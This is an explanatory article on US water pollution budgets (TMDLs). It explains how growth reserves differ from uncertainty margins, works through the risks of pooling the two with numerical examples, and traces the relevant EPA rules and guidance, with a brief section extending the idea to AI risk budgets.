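# Confusing Growth Reserves with Uncertainty Margins in Pollution and Risk Budgets

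## What a pollution budget holds back, and why

A pollution budget limits how much of a pollutant a river, lake or air basin may receive in a given time and divides that amount among the sources that release it. The best-known American kind is the total maximum daily load (TMDL). The Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, requires each state to draw up a TMDL for every water body it lists as failing its quality standards. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then approves the TMDL or writes a replacement.

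Planners often hold back part of the total. Some of it may be a growth reserve, which US water plans call reserve capacity, for factories, sewage plants and suburbs that do not exist yet. Another part is an uncertainty margin, which US water law calls the margin of safety, held back because the planners' estimates may be wrong. The two look alike on paper because nobody currently has permission to release either amount of pollution. But planners expect someone to use the growth reserve eventually, and they hope that nothing will ever use the margin.

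### From a quality standard to kilograms a day

A pollution budget starts with a water quality standard. A state decides what a stretch of water is for, such as swimming or a trout fishery, and sets criteria that protect that use. For a pollutant like phosphorus, the criterion is often a concentration. Regulators cannot divide a concentration among factories and farms, so they convert it into a load, which is a weight of pollutant per day. The largest load the water can receive and still meet its standard is its loading capacity.

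In the simplest case, the conversion is one multiplication. If a river carries a million cubic metres of water a day and the standard allows 0.1 grams of phosphorus per cubic metre, the river can take 100,000 grams, or 100 kilograms, a day. Few rivers are that simple, because pollutants settle, decay and wash back out of the mud, and a load that a spring flood dilutes easily can exceed the standard in a dry August. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* lists methods that range from simple mass balances like this one to complex water quality models.

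Next the planners estimate how much of the pollutant each source now adds to the water, compare the total with the loading capacity, and assign each source or group of sources an allocation. Sewage works, some storm drains and large livestock operations are point sources. They need federal discharge permits, whose limits must be consistent with the allocation. Nearly everything else, from farm fields to natural background, counts as nonpoint. Regulators rely on a mix of local rules, grants and voluntary measures for these sources, and the allocations are less certain. EPA's *Guidance for Water Quality-based Decisions* (1991) describes nonpoint allocations as best estimates, which may be reasonably accurate or no more than "gross allotments".

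The whole budget fits in one line, here in the form that the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* uses, with the abbreviations spelled out:

TMDL = wasteload allocations + load allocations + margin of safety + reserve capacity

Wasteload allocations are the shares of the budget assigned to point sources, and load allocations are the shares assigned to nonpoint sources and natural background. The margin of safety covers uncertainty, and reserve capacity covers future growth. These four terms add up to the loading capacity, so a kilogram added to one has to come out of another.

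EPA's equation ends with the margin of safety. Some states add a fourth term for growth, though its name and scope vary. *TMDL Calculations*, a set of Texas workshop slides by Millican, labels it "future growth". The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, in definitions that took effect in October 1981, limited it to new or expanding point sources, which leaves out the extra runoff from a new housing estate. A budget can also provide for growth without the fourth term, because EPA's definitions let planners give an ordinary allocation to a future source.

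An imaginary river with a loading capacity of 100 kilograms a day will serve as the running example.

| Part of the budget | Kilograms a day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteload allocations | 25 | Existing pipes |
| Load allocations | 50 | Existing runoff and natural background |
| Reserve capacity (growth reserve) | 10 | New and expanding sources |
| Margin of safety (uncertainty margin) | 15 | Errors in the estimates |
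| Loading capacity | 100 | |

### What should draw on each amount

Existing sources may release a combined 75 kilograms a day. Without a growth reserve they could release 85, but the first town that wanted a new sewage works would have to persuade an existing source to cut back. With the reserve, the town can avoid that negotiation, but all existing sources have to make deeper cuts.

Dischargers should draw on the reserve by applying for a permit. A town asks for 4 kilograms a day, the agency checks that the discharge qualifies and issues a permit, and 4 kilograms move from reserve capacity into the wasteload allocations. This decision is called a release. Afterward the reserve holds 6, the pipes are allocated 29, and the total is still 100. If growth matches the forecast, further releases reduce the reserve to zero and raise the allocations to 85. An empty growth reserve at the end of the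 planning period is therefore a sign that the plan worked.

The uncertainty margin is used up when an estimate turns out to be wrong, not when someone applies for it, and by then the pollution is usually in the water already. The error can be in the estimate of what the river tolerates or in the estimate of what the sources release. EPA defines the margin by the uncertain link between pollutant loads and water quality. For example, the river might tolerate 88 kilograms instead of 100. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency ties the margin to uncertainty in the allocations, such as runoff that planners put at 50 kilograms but that might really be 57. If the true capacity is 88 kilograms and the growth reserve is fully used, the sources release 85 kilograms and the river still meets its standard. The error has used 12 of the margin's 15 kilograms, all of which would remain if the original estimate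 had been right.

An intact margin is thus the good outcome, but it is easy to mistake for idle capacity. *Third Party TMDLs* (Werbach, 2010), a slide deck on TMDLs that outside parties help to write, warns that the margin "is not a temporary thing" and "can't be used later", and puts a not-equal sign in front of the words "future growth". A margin may be a stated number, like the 15 kilograms here, or it may be hidden in cautious assumptions, such as a calculation in which no sediment settles out of the water. The mistake is harder to spot in the second case because the margin has no line of its own.

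Planners can revise the margin later. Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources rules from the 1980s called for a review of each total load at least every five years, with a recalculation if the stream had changed or the modelling had improved. Suppose several years of measurements confirm that the river in the example can take 100 kilograms and show that the possible error is smaller than planners had feared. They could then justify reducing the margin to 10 kilograms and giving the other 5 to sources, because they would know more about the river. Reducing the margin because a factory needs 5 kilograms would produce the same table of numbers, but without any new knowledge to support the change.

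### Three forms of confusion

A plan may pool the two reserves from the start, holding back 25 kilograms "for growth and uncertainty" without saying how much is for each. Crumpacker and Butkus (2009), in *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, write that a stated margin can also include reserve capacity for unknown population growth or for the effects of climate change, which would make it a pooled reserve. Pooling has an advantage, since growth that never comes leaves more to cover error, but it is hard to know when to stop drawing on the pool for growth. Suppose three new plants ask for 8 kilograms each, one after another, and each time the agency finds enough in the pool. After the third permit, 1 kilogram is left to cover every error in the science. No official has broken a rule, because the plan never specified that 10 kilograms were meant for growth and 15 for error.

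**The margin used for growth.** Here the plan does list the reserve and the margin separately. Newcomers use up the 10 kilograms of reserve, another factory applies for 5, and the agency takes them from the margin. Allocations now come to 90 and the margin to 10. The budget still adds up to 100, so an audit of the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, but the plan can now absorb only a smaller error in the estimate of the river's capacity. If true capacity is 88 kilograms, the original plan would have met the standard with 3 to spare, and the amended one exceeds it by 2. Agencies are most tempted to use the margin this way when no error has come to light, but that may only mean that nobody has checked recently.

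**The growth reserve spent on errors.** A new survey finds that runoff brings in 58 kilograms a day, not 50. The agency covers the difference from the growth reserve, which drops to 2, and leaves the margin at 15. This harms the river less than the previous case, because the extra 8 kilograms were already flowing in and the agency has authorised nothing new. But a town that planned its future sewage works around the reserve now finds it nearly empty, while existing sources of runoff escape a cut that the agency might otherwise have asked of them. The margin also remains under pressure, because the next applicant will see only 2 kilograms in the reserve and ask about the 15 in the margin.

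The agency could make any of these changes openly, by revising the budget and giving its reasons. They become confusions when officials treat kilograms as interchangeable just because nobody is using them yet.

### Dividing a probability instead of a load

A regulator can divide a probability of harm much as it divides a load of phosphorus. British aviation officials did so for the supersonic airliner Concorde, according to a historical note in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour and guessed that failures in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents, which gave a total for system failures of one in ten million. Checking the sum over every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an airliner has at most a hundred ways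 for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour. The hundred shares use up the whole total, so nothing is set aside separately for hazards that a later design might add or for errors in the estimates. There is slack only if the aircraft has fewer than a hundred such failure conditions.

A catastrophic AI risk budget would apply the idea to artificial intelligence by capping the total probability of an AI-caused catastrophe and dividing that total among developers, models or years. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), recent laws in California and New York set the threshold for a catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

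Two papers already propose parts of such a budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems and treats it as a budget that developers "spend". A developer might assign a larger share to coding ability, which brings a risk of cyberattacks, and less to something else. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) writes the budget of a single AI system as the sum of three limits, one each for its data, hardware and models. It measures expected harm (probability multiplied by severity), but the sum has the same structure as the TMDL equation without the two held-back terms. Neither scheme splits a total among rival developers, which would be the closest equivalent to dividing a river's pollution limit among many pipes.

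If a ceiling of 1 per cent over some fixed period were divided in the proportions of the running example, existing developers would share 0.75 percentage points. Another 0.10 would be held for new developers and more capable models, and 0.15 would be left unused in case the risk estimates were too low. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests something similar to this last share, a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failures of a system and the threshold of unacceptable risk.

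Nobody could estimate these figures today as confidently as a river engineer could, and leading developers mostly do not try. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers usually trigger extra precautions at a capability threshold, a level of performance that stands in for risk, rather than at a probability of harm. Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but the baselines differ and shift, sometimes to a competitor's latest model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk across the industry could then rise undetected.

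## What theory says about merging the two

How much harm a merger does depends on how wrong the planners' estimates could be. In the running example, their best estimate of the river's loading capacity is 100 kilograms a day. They allot 75 to existing sources, 10 to the growth reserve and 15 to the uncertainty margin. Suppose the true capacity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. It then has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 90 and 110, and is equally likely to be above or below 100.

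### The price of each permit

Working out the chance of overloading the river takes two steps. Subtract the mean capacity from the load and divide by the standard deviation, which gives the distance between the two in standard deviations. Then look up the share of a normal distribution that lies below that point, written Φ:

Chance of exceeding capacity = Φ((load − 100) ÷ 10)

*Predicting the Frequency of Water Quality Standard Violations* (Borsuk, Stow and Reckhow, 2002) uses the same formula with the roles reversed, so that the pollutant concentration varies and the legal limit stays fixed.

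If the plan works as designed, existing sources release 75 kilograms, new sources use the full growth reserve of 10, and the total load is 85. That is 15 kilograms, or 1.5 standard deviations, below the mean capacity, so the load has a 6.7 per cent chance of exceeding the true capacity (Φ(−1.5) = 0.067).

If the 25 kilograms are in one pool and growth uses 20, the load is 95, only half a standard deviation below the mean, and the chance rises to 30.9 per cent. If growth uses all 25, the load equals the mean and the chance is 50 per cent.

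| Growth permitted (kg a day) | Total load | Standard deviations from the mean | Chance of exceeding true capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | −2.5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 85 | −1.5 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 90 | −1.0 | 15.9% |
| 20 | 95 | −0.5 | 30.9% |
| 25 | 100 | 0 | 50.0% |

Permits of the same size can add different amounts of risk. In the earlier case of three plants that each apply for 8 kilograms, the first permit raises the chance of overload from 0.6 to 4.5 per cent, the second to 18.4 per cent and the third to 46.0 per cent. An agency that checks only whether the pool still holds 8 kilograms would treat all three applications alike.

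The opposite error, using the growth reserve to cover an underestimate of existing pollution, looks harmless at first. Suppose no new sources have arrived, but a survey finds that existing ones release 85 kilograms rather than 75. The agency charges the extra 10 to the growth reserve, which drops to zero. At a load of 85 kilograms the risk is 6.7 per cent, which the plan accepted for a river with its growth reserve fully used. The risk was also 6.7 per cent before the survey, although the planners believed it was 0.6 per cent.

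Because the growth reserve is empty, the next applicant's 10 kilograms can come only out of the margin. Granting them raises the load to 95 and the risk to 30.9 per cent. Using the growth reserve to cover the error is therefore safe only if the agency then allows no further increase in load. Alternatively, the agency could make existing sources cut the 10 kilograms they were never supposed to release. That would return the load to 75 and the growth reserve to 10, and the new applicant could have its permit at the original risk of 6.7 per cent.

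Borsuk and his co-authors also start from the cut in pollution that gives a 50 per cent chance of meeting the standard, and define the margin of safety as the further cut needed to reach a higher level of confidence. In the running example, a load of 100 gives 50 per cent confidence and a load of 85 gives 93.3 per cent. Under this definition, once growth has used up the pool, no margin of safety remains, however cautious the original plan was.

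Their own case was the Neuse River estuary in North Carolina, where nitrogen feeds algae. The state standard caps chlorophyll, a measure of algae, at 40 micrograms per litre, and EPA guidelines allowed violations in up to a tenth of samples. Borsuk and colleagues predicted that the estuary's three troubled sections would all comply only if nitrogen fell by half or more. Even with a cut of half, they had just 50 per cent confidence that one section would comply, so a plan that stopped at that cut would have had no margin there.

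### How far to trust these percentages

The assumed standard deviation of 10 is probably too low. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the models behind water budgets in *Assessing the TMDL Approach to Water Quality Management* (2001). It cited prediction errors of roughly 30 to 40 per cent for relatively simple models that estimate average phosphorus or nitrogen concentrations from measured yearly loads. For a more elaborate model of plankton in Lake Ontario, half of the errors fell between 44 and 91 per cent.

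Those are errors in predicted concentrations, which do not translate directly into errors in capacity. But if the standard deviation of capacity were 30, the plan would have a 30.9 per cent chance of overloading the river even with its margin intact. Getting that chance back to 6.7 per cent would take a margin of 45 kilograms, leaving 55 for all sources, when existing ones alone release 75.

Dilks and Freedman (2004), in *Improved Consideration of the Margin of Safety in Total Maximum Daily Load Development*, say that one obstacle to calculating margins rigorously is that the result can be too large to put into practice where data are poor. They also found no policy on how much protection a margin should provide. Even when the formula shows that a permit raises the risk from 6.7 to 30.9 per cent, officials still have to decide which of those risks is acceptable. A bigger margin may also force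 sources to pay for controls that the river did not need.

Planners have methods for calculating the uncertainty margin. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's 2017 guidance explains that they can assume a distribution for a model's results, derive confidence intervals from it, and use those to set an explicit margin. The conference paper *Estimation of TMDLs and Margin of Safety under Conditions of Uncertainty* (2009) calculates the margin for a hypothetical lake at different degrees of protection, and checks normal and log-normal approximations against full simulation. However, the National Research Council found that in common practice the margin was typically an arbitrarily chosen safety factor.

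The width of the curve matters more here than its shape. With the same mean and standard deviation, a log-normal distribution, which is skewed and never drops below zero, gives risks of 5.7, 32.1 and 52.0 per cent at loads of 85, 95 and 100. Patil and Deng (2011), in *Bayesian approach to estimating margin of safety for total maximum daily load development*, studied summer oxygen levels in Louisiana's Lower Amite River. The standard deviation rose from 1.88 to 2.10 milligrams per litre when they counted total uncertainty. The same proportional increase in the running example would raise the designed plan's risk from 6.7 to about 9 per cent.

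The curve leaves out errors that nobody can sensibly assign a probability, such as those caused by a process the modellers have not thought of. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that probability calculations help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but that engineers still need safety factors for dangers without meaningful probabilities. On that view, part of the 15 kilograms protects against things the 6.7 per cent leaves out, and growth that uses up the margin removes this protection without changing any calculated risk.

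So the percentages are best read as conditional on the estimates being about as good as the planners assume. They show how fast risk rises as growth uses up the margin, but not how often agencies let that happen.

### The best case for one pool

The statistical argument for pooling is strong, and it is easiest to see in a slightly different budget. Suppose the allocations already cover all forecast growth, and the held-back amount is only for surprises. The errors in the growth forecast and in the scientific estimates both average zero, with standard deviations of 6 and 8 kilograms a day, respectively.

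To cover a normally distributed need 95 per cent of the time, planners must hold back 1.645 standard deviations. Separate accounts therefore require:

Growth: 1.645 × 6 = 9.9
Error: 1.645 × 8 = 13.2
Total: 23.0

For a single pool, what matters is the spread of the two needs added together. If they are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

Combined standard deviation = √(6² + 8²) = √100 = 10
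Pool: 1.645 × 10 = 16.5

The pool is 6.6 kilograms, or 29 per cent, smaller, so existing sources could go on releasing that amount. It can be smaller because bad surprises in growth and in the science seldom coincide.

Insurers rely on the same effect. *On unbalanced data and common shock models in stochastic loss reserving* (2020) gives margins for two lines of business, bodily injury and accident benefits. At the 95 per cent level, the margins are 40,566 and 32,960 if the insurer covers each line separately, but 52,525 in total if it covers them together. The saving is 28.6 per cent, almost the same as in the river example.

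Kujawski (2002), in *Why projects often fail even with high cost contingencies*, imagines a project with two independent risks. Each has a 30 per cent chance of occurring and would cost between $10,000 and $70,000, most likely $30,000. A shared contingency of $44,000 gives the project an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget. If the project manager instead gives $22,000 to each of two subsystem managers, each has a 74 per cent chance of staying within that amount, so the chance that both do is 0.74 × 0.74, or 55 per cent. The chance falls because money that one manager does not need can no longer cover the other's overrun.

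In Kujawski's story, the lucky manager spends the spare $22,000 on extra features, while the unlucky one runs $15,000 short and the project fails. Kujawski concludes that the contingency should stay in one central fund and be paid out as needs arise.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, gives similar advice in its cost guide's *Allocating, Phasing, and Converting a Risk Adjusted Cost Estimate*. It says management should hold contingency money until specific needs appear. One reason is that a single risk often affects several parts of a project at once, so money assigned in advance to one part leaves the others short.

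The case for pooling is weaker for a river than for a project budget. Kujawski's project fails if either manager runs out, because money in one account cannot pay bills in the other. The river exceeds its standard only if the total load is too high, regardless of how the reserve is split between accounts. Unused growth room therefore offsets an error just as well as the margin does. In this example, two separate accounts totalling 23 kilograms would leave only about a 1 per cent chance of overload, because a low need in one offsets a high need in the other even without pooling. Formally pooling the accounts only lets planners hold back less and lets growth use the part that would otherwise have stayed in the margin.

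Still, 6.6 kilograms a day could be worth a lot to a town or a group of farmers. The calculation assumes that the two needs are independent, that chance determines both, and that the agency can see each need when it arises. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the saving may not be real.

### When growth and error rise together

Independence is the easiest assumption to put into numbers. The correlation between two needs, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. The general formula for the combined spread is:

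Combined standard deviation = √(6² + 8² + 2 × ρ × 6 × 8)

| Correlation (ρ) | Combined standard deviation | Pool needed for 95% cover | Saving over separate accounts (23.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 1, the standard deviations add, 6 + 8 = 14, and the pool has to be as large as the two accounts together. This result does not depend on the normal distribution. *Diversification quotients* (2022) proves for a broad class of risk measures that combining risks has no benefit when they move in perfect step. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) gives an example in which a member whose losses move that way gets no diversification from joining a pool, and is worse off if the pool compensates only for the extra expected cost.

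Perfect correlation is unlikely in a river, but some correlation is plausible. A housing boom brings applications for new sewage capacity and also paves over fields, so that runoff exceeds the estimate. Growth and uncertainty can also be hard to separate. EPA (2015) hosts slides from a 2015 workshop that list land-use changes and economic forces among the uncertainties planners cannot quantify, although those same forces drive growth.

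Climate can also link several errors. According to *Optimization of Agricultural and Urban BMPs to Meet Phosphorus and Sediment Loading Targets*, a study of a Kansas watershed, researchers worry that heavier rain will wash more pollutant into rivers and that the measures to hold it back will become less effective. A plan that treated these two effects as unrelated would understate its error.

Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards, in *Incorporating Psychological Influences in Probabilistic Cost Analysis*, point out that it is tempting to leave out correlation. An analyst who treats every cost in a project as independent can make the total look arbitrarily certain by dividing the project into more pieces. They recommend looking for common causes, such as shared technology or management, and including the correlations in the model.

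That requires some idea of how strong the correlations are. In *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005), the National Research Council contrasts projects with company shares, whose price histories show how they move together. No such database exists for first-time or one-of-a-kind projects. A river basin with one plan and one history of growth has much the same problem, so a planner who sets ρ at zero is usually guessing. The pool of 16.5 kilograms depends on that guess, whereas separate accounts totalling 23 kilograms would be enough even if the correlation were perfect.

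### Growth comes by permit

The assumption that chance determines both needs is harder to defend. An agency decides how much growth to permit, for example when it grants a factory's permit, but nobody decides how much phosphorus a river tolerates. Kujawski makes a closely related objection when he explains why the 80 per cent figure no longer held after the manager split the fund. He writes that allocating contingency is "a decision process", so the branches of a chance diagram do not describe it properly.

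The difference shows up when growth does not behave like a random draw. Keep the pool of 16.5 kilograms and the scientific error with its standard deviation of 8, and let the agency grant growth permits until some limit stops it:

| Growth permitted beyond forecast (kg a day) | Left to cover error | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 from its own account, with a separate margin | 13.2 | 5% |
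| 9.9 from the pool | 6.6 | 21% |
| All 16.5 from the pool | 0 | 50% |

The pool was supposed to give 95 per cent protection, but it does so only if growth is as likely to fall short of the forecast as to exceed it. Once applicants reliably use all the available room, low growth no longer offsets unfavourable scientific errors, and the smaller pool provides a smaller margin against them.

In project management, Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards call the habit of spending whatever has been budgeted "Money Allocated Is Money Spent". It is similar to Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available. They cite a 1990s study at the aerospace company Lockheed that found this habit to be among the main causes of high costs and overruns.

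The clearest account comes from the National Research Council's 2005 report, which deals with almost the same confusion as the one in pollution budgets. A builder might count 1,000 valves on a project's drawings. Past projects have used, on average, 17 per cent more valves than their drawings showed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The builder orders 170 extra valves to correct the usual undercount, plus another 164 to reduce the chance of running out to 5 per cent. The project will probably use the 170 and leave the 164 unused.

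People often call both amounts "contingency". Project managers tend to think of the 170 and feel entitled to spend everything, while owners tend to think of the 164 and expect some money back. The managers usually get their way. According to the council, relatively few projects return leftover contingency to the sponsor, and if the risks never materialise, the money is spent on something else, such as improvements. The 170 valves resemble a growth reserve and the 164 an uncertainty margin. Giving both the same name was enough to put the uncertainty margin at risk, even though nothing was in short supply.

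The evidence is thinner for pollution permits. In a two-part article that began in December 2005, the law professor Stensvaag examined a US clean-air programme that lets areas with clean air become more polluted by fixed increments. Stensvaag concluded that regulators implement the programme to maximise industrial growth. This conclusion comes from reading the rules and how officials interpret them, not from measuring how applicants respond to spare room, but it suggests that regulators will not always resist applicants.

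There is also evidence that a pooled reserve need not be used up. In a worked example in *Triage the Subprojects* (Koellner, 2024), the managers of several programmes share a portfolio-level contingency fund that goes largely unused. Koellner treats this as a fault and proposes giving more of the fund to individual programmes. One worked example cannot settle how real organisations behave. A project manager can spend a budget without asking, whereas a factory needs an agency's approval. An agency with firm rules for releases could therefore, in principle, keep a pooled reserve intact. Those rules would have to specify how much of the pool growth may use, however, which would in effect divide it into separate accounts.

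### Errors do not apply for permits

Whoever runs a central fund also needs to know when to draw on it. Kujawski's unlucky manager knew exactly how much money was missing, and cost overruns generally show up in an invoice. Scientific errors often leave no such record. The river in the earlier example could really take only 88 kilograms, but its water still met the standard, so nobody had a reason to investigate, and the agency's records would show the whole margin still available.

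*Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that engineers generally do not know how much reserve strength their structures have, because most structures do not collapse. It adds that engineers can more easily observe hydraulic systems, such as pipes and weirs, in service. An agency that samples a river diligently can also catch some errors. But clean samples at today's load do not show how much more pollution the river could take, and a run of wet years may hide a problem that a drought would expose.

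When a single reserve covers both growth and uncertainty, growth has the advantage. A request for growth comes with a named applicant, a number of jobs and a deadline, while errors in the estimates go unnoticed until the standard is breached.

The effect of pooling also depends on the period considered. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) proves that under a proportional sharing rule, joining a pool never raises a member's chance of eventually going broke. It also reports an earlier result by Denuit and Robert (2023) that over a limited period, a member who joins with no reserve is more likely to go broke inside the pool than outside. The comparison with a river is loose, because growth and errors in a river's budget are not members who pay into a pool. But the results show that a long-run benefit may not hold within a single planning period, even when every claim is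 random.

Needs that do meet the conditions can still be pooled. Suppose the standard deviations of 6 and 8 belonged to two scientific errors, one in the estimate of runoff and one in the estimate of the river's capacity. If the errors are independent, a single margin of 16.5 kilograms covers them as reliably as in the earlier calculation. They offset each other in the water whether or not anyone measures them, and nobody can apply for a permit to use the margin. Several towns could likewise share one growth reserve, so that room one town leaves unused is available to another. That reserve does not have to meet a 95 per cent standard, because its size is a choice about how much growth to allow, and the agency can enforce that limit by refusing the next permit.

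## What US water rules and approved plans say

US law requires an uncertainty margin in every TMDL but lets each state decide whether to add a growth reserve. The two amounts come from different legal texts, and EPA has proposed different procedures for releasing them. In the running example, a state could give a town 4 kilograms a day from the growth reserve after notifying EPA, but it would need EPA's approval to take the same amount from the margin.

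### A compulsory margin and an optional reserve

Section 303(d)(1)(C) of the Clean Water Act, in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, requires states to set each TMDL at the level necessary to implement the water quality standard, allowing for seasonal variations and a margin of safety. The margin must account for "any lack of knowledge" about how effluent limitations, which cap what a source may discharge, relate to water quality. It therefore covers uncertainty about how the river will respond to a given set of caps, and section 303(d) does not mention growth.

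The wording leaves room for argument about which errors the margin should cover. Planners who misjudge how quickly phosphorus settles out of the water have misjudged the link between discharges and water quality. But a plan that underestimates how much phosphorus farms release today will fail even if it gets that link right. The next paragraph of the Act, which covers rivers warmed by factories and power stations, requires a margin for lack of knowledge about the temperature criteria. The paragraph on other pollutants does not mention doubts about the criteria.

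EPA's regulations include growth in allocations by defining an allocation as a share of the loading capacity that belongs to an "existing or future" source. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, still has this wording in its copy, which was last checked for updates in February 2026.

EPA's *Considerations for Revising and Withdrawing TMDLs* (2012), a draft memo to the states, quotes the official definition of a TMDL as the sum of the allocations for point sources, nonpoint sources and natural background. Future sources can be part of that sum, but the definition has no term for the margin of safety. A separate rule on how to calculate the load requires planners to include one.

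The state needs a new plan when an error is larger than the margin. Under EPA's 1991 guidance, states should not wait for perfect data. Where data are poor, they can adopt a TMDL in phases, monitor the water, and revise the TMDL if the standard is not being met. Suppose the river in the running example can actually take only 80 kilograms, and sources release 85 with the growth reserve fully used. Monitoring eventually shows that the river fails its standard, and the state has to recalculate the whole budget from a loading capacity of 80.

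The Act also restricts when states can loosen existing discharge limits. While a river fails its standard, a state may revise limits based on a TMDL only if all the revised limits together will ensure that the river meets the standard, or if the state removes the use, such as swimming, that the river cannot support. Once the river meets its standard, any revision must fit the antidegradation policy, which protects water that is already clean enough. A run of good samples therefore does not entitle officials to give the margin to existing dischargers. These restrictions do not cover a factory applying for its first permit, because it has no limit to revise.

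### Rules that listed both amounts

Wisconsin's rules separated reserve capacity from the margin of safety as early as 1981. The state's Department of Natural Resources defined the total load as the sum of the shares for point sources and nonpoint sources, a reserve capacity and a margin of safety. The reserve and the margin each had their own section. To set a limit for a lone discharger, officials subtracted both amounts, and any share for runoff, from the total.

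However, the growth reserve and the margin were both zero unless the rules for a particular stream gave another figure. A zero reserve is a choice not to plan for growth. The zero default for the margin is odd because federal law requires a margin. The state could have met that requirement through cautious assumptions. A note in the rules describes something similar for runoff, whose effects officials would normally include in the water quality model, but there is no such note for the margin. An official who saw a zero margin could not tell whether the caution was elsewhere in the calculation or missing.

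EPA tried to write a similar separation into federal rules in July 2000. Its *Revisions to the Water Quality Planning and Management Regulation* (2000) listed eleven elements that every TMDL would have to contain, including a margin of safety and, as a separate element, an allowance for reasonably foreseeable increases in pollutant loads. EPA's *Final TMDL Rule* (2000), a short fact sheet for the public, also listed the two separately.

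EPA found authority for both the uncertainty margin and the growth allowance in the same sentence of the Act. It based the margin on the phrase about lack of knowledge and the allowance on the word "implement". It argued that a state implements a standard only if the river keeps meeting it over time, which is hard to demonstrate when the plan has no room for new pollution.

The 2000 rule would also have specified that the margin covers uncertainty in pollutant loads, water quality modelling and monitoring, so a mistaken estimate of farm runoff would clearly have counted. Some commenters objected that water quality standards already allow for scientific uncertainty. EPA replied that the margin covers uncertainty about whether a TMDL will achieve the standard, not uncertainty about the standard itself.

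Many commenters objected to the growth allowance, telling EPA that decisions about growth belonged to local governments. Others feared that the allowance would make plans stricter than necessary and unfairly burden current dischargers.

EPA kept the requirement but made it easier to meet. A state that expected no increase could comply by saying so and briefly explaining why, though it might have to revise the TMDL quickly if a new discharger arrived. A state that included an allowance could hold it as a single amount without naming the facilities or activities that would receive it. The state could then count new loads against that amount without revising the TMDL.

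EPA also reworded the allowance to cover increases in load from any cause. The new wording sounded less like a control on growth, but it made growth harder to distinguish from error. If a later survey finds 58 kilograms of runoff where the plan assumed 50, the extra 8 may be a real increase or an old undercount. The survey may not show which, and an official could count either against the allowance.

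The rule never took effect. Congress had barred EPA from spending money to implement it before it was published. States, industry and farm groups, and environmental organisations then filed ten legal challenges, alleging more than 50 defects. EPA's *Withdrawal of Revisions to the Water Quality Planning and Management Regulation* (2003), published on 19 March, cancelled the rule as of 18 April, twelve days before it was due to start. EPA cited the controversy, the litigation and the need for significant changes. Of roughly 90 written comments, more than 90 per cent supported the withdrawal.

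The older 1985 regulations, as amended in 1992, stayed in force. They do not require a state to reserve anything for growth, or to explain why it has not. The broader list of errors that the margin was meant to cover also lapsed, which left states with the wording in the statute.

EPA staff went on teaching the distinction anyway. In slides for EPA's Midwest office, Werbach warns that the margin "can't be used later" and advises planners who know a facility is going to expand to give it the larger load from the start, so they don't have to modify the plan. The example in the slides is a river that can take 100 pounds, with 15 for the margin, 60 for the load allocations and 25 for the wasteload allocations. Growth has no separate line, so any room for an expanding facility would have to be within the 25.

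### Notice for the reserve, approval for the margin

The 2012 draft memo contains the fullest account of how a state can release held-back capacity. By then states had more than 46,000 TMDLs, and neither the regulations nor guidance specifically addressed how to change one. EPA proposed treating some changes as revisions, which generally need the same federal approval as a new TMDL. For other changes, it recommended only that the state notify EPA 30 days in advance.

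| Change to the running example | Procedure in the 2012 draft memo |
|---|---|
| A new sewage works gets 4 kilograms from the growth reserve | Notice to EPA; the state updates its records |
| One existing pipe gives up 4 kilograms to another | Notice to EPA; public comment during permitting |
| The share for farm runoff falls by 4 kilograms to make room for a factory | Revision with EPA approval |
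| The margin falls from 15 to 10 kilograms to make room for a factory | Revision with EPA approval |
| The margin falls from 15 to 10 kilograms because measurements have improved | Revision with EPA approval |

To use the growth reserve, a state should tell EPA in advance, record the release in the TMDL file and keep total releases within the reserve. EPA also recommends a tracking system and suggests that new plans describe how the state expects to divide the reserve. The discharger still needs a permit, but the state does not have to reopen the plan, because EPA and the public could object when the state set the reserve.

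EPA gives this as a reason to have a growth reserve. If a growing town needs a new sewage works and the plan has no reserve, the state may have to raise the total for point sources and lower the total for runoff, which is a revision. The overall budget stays at 100 kilograms, but the plan can become riskier because the new works will certainly discharge, while the farms may never make the matching cut. EPA therefore expects the state to keep providing "reasonable assurance" that the reductions in runoff will happen.

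The memo always treats a change to the margin as a revision, so the state should notify the public, respond to comments and obtain EPA's approval. Under the Act, EPA has 30 days to approve or disapprove a load that a state submits, and if it disapproves, another 30 days to set one itself. The memo also covers changes in the assumptions behind the margin, which protects margins that are built into those assumptions rather than listed separately. If a plan's margin comes from assuming that no sediment settles out of the water, a state must go through the revision process before it replaces that assumption with a more favourable one and issues permits for the additional load.

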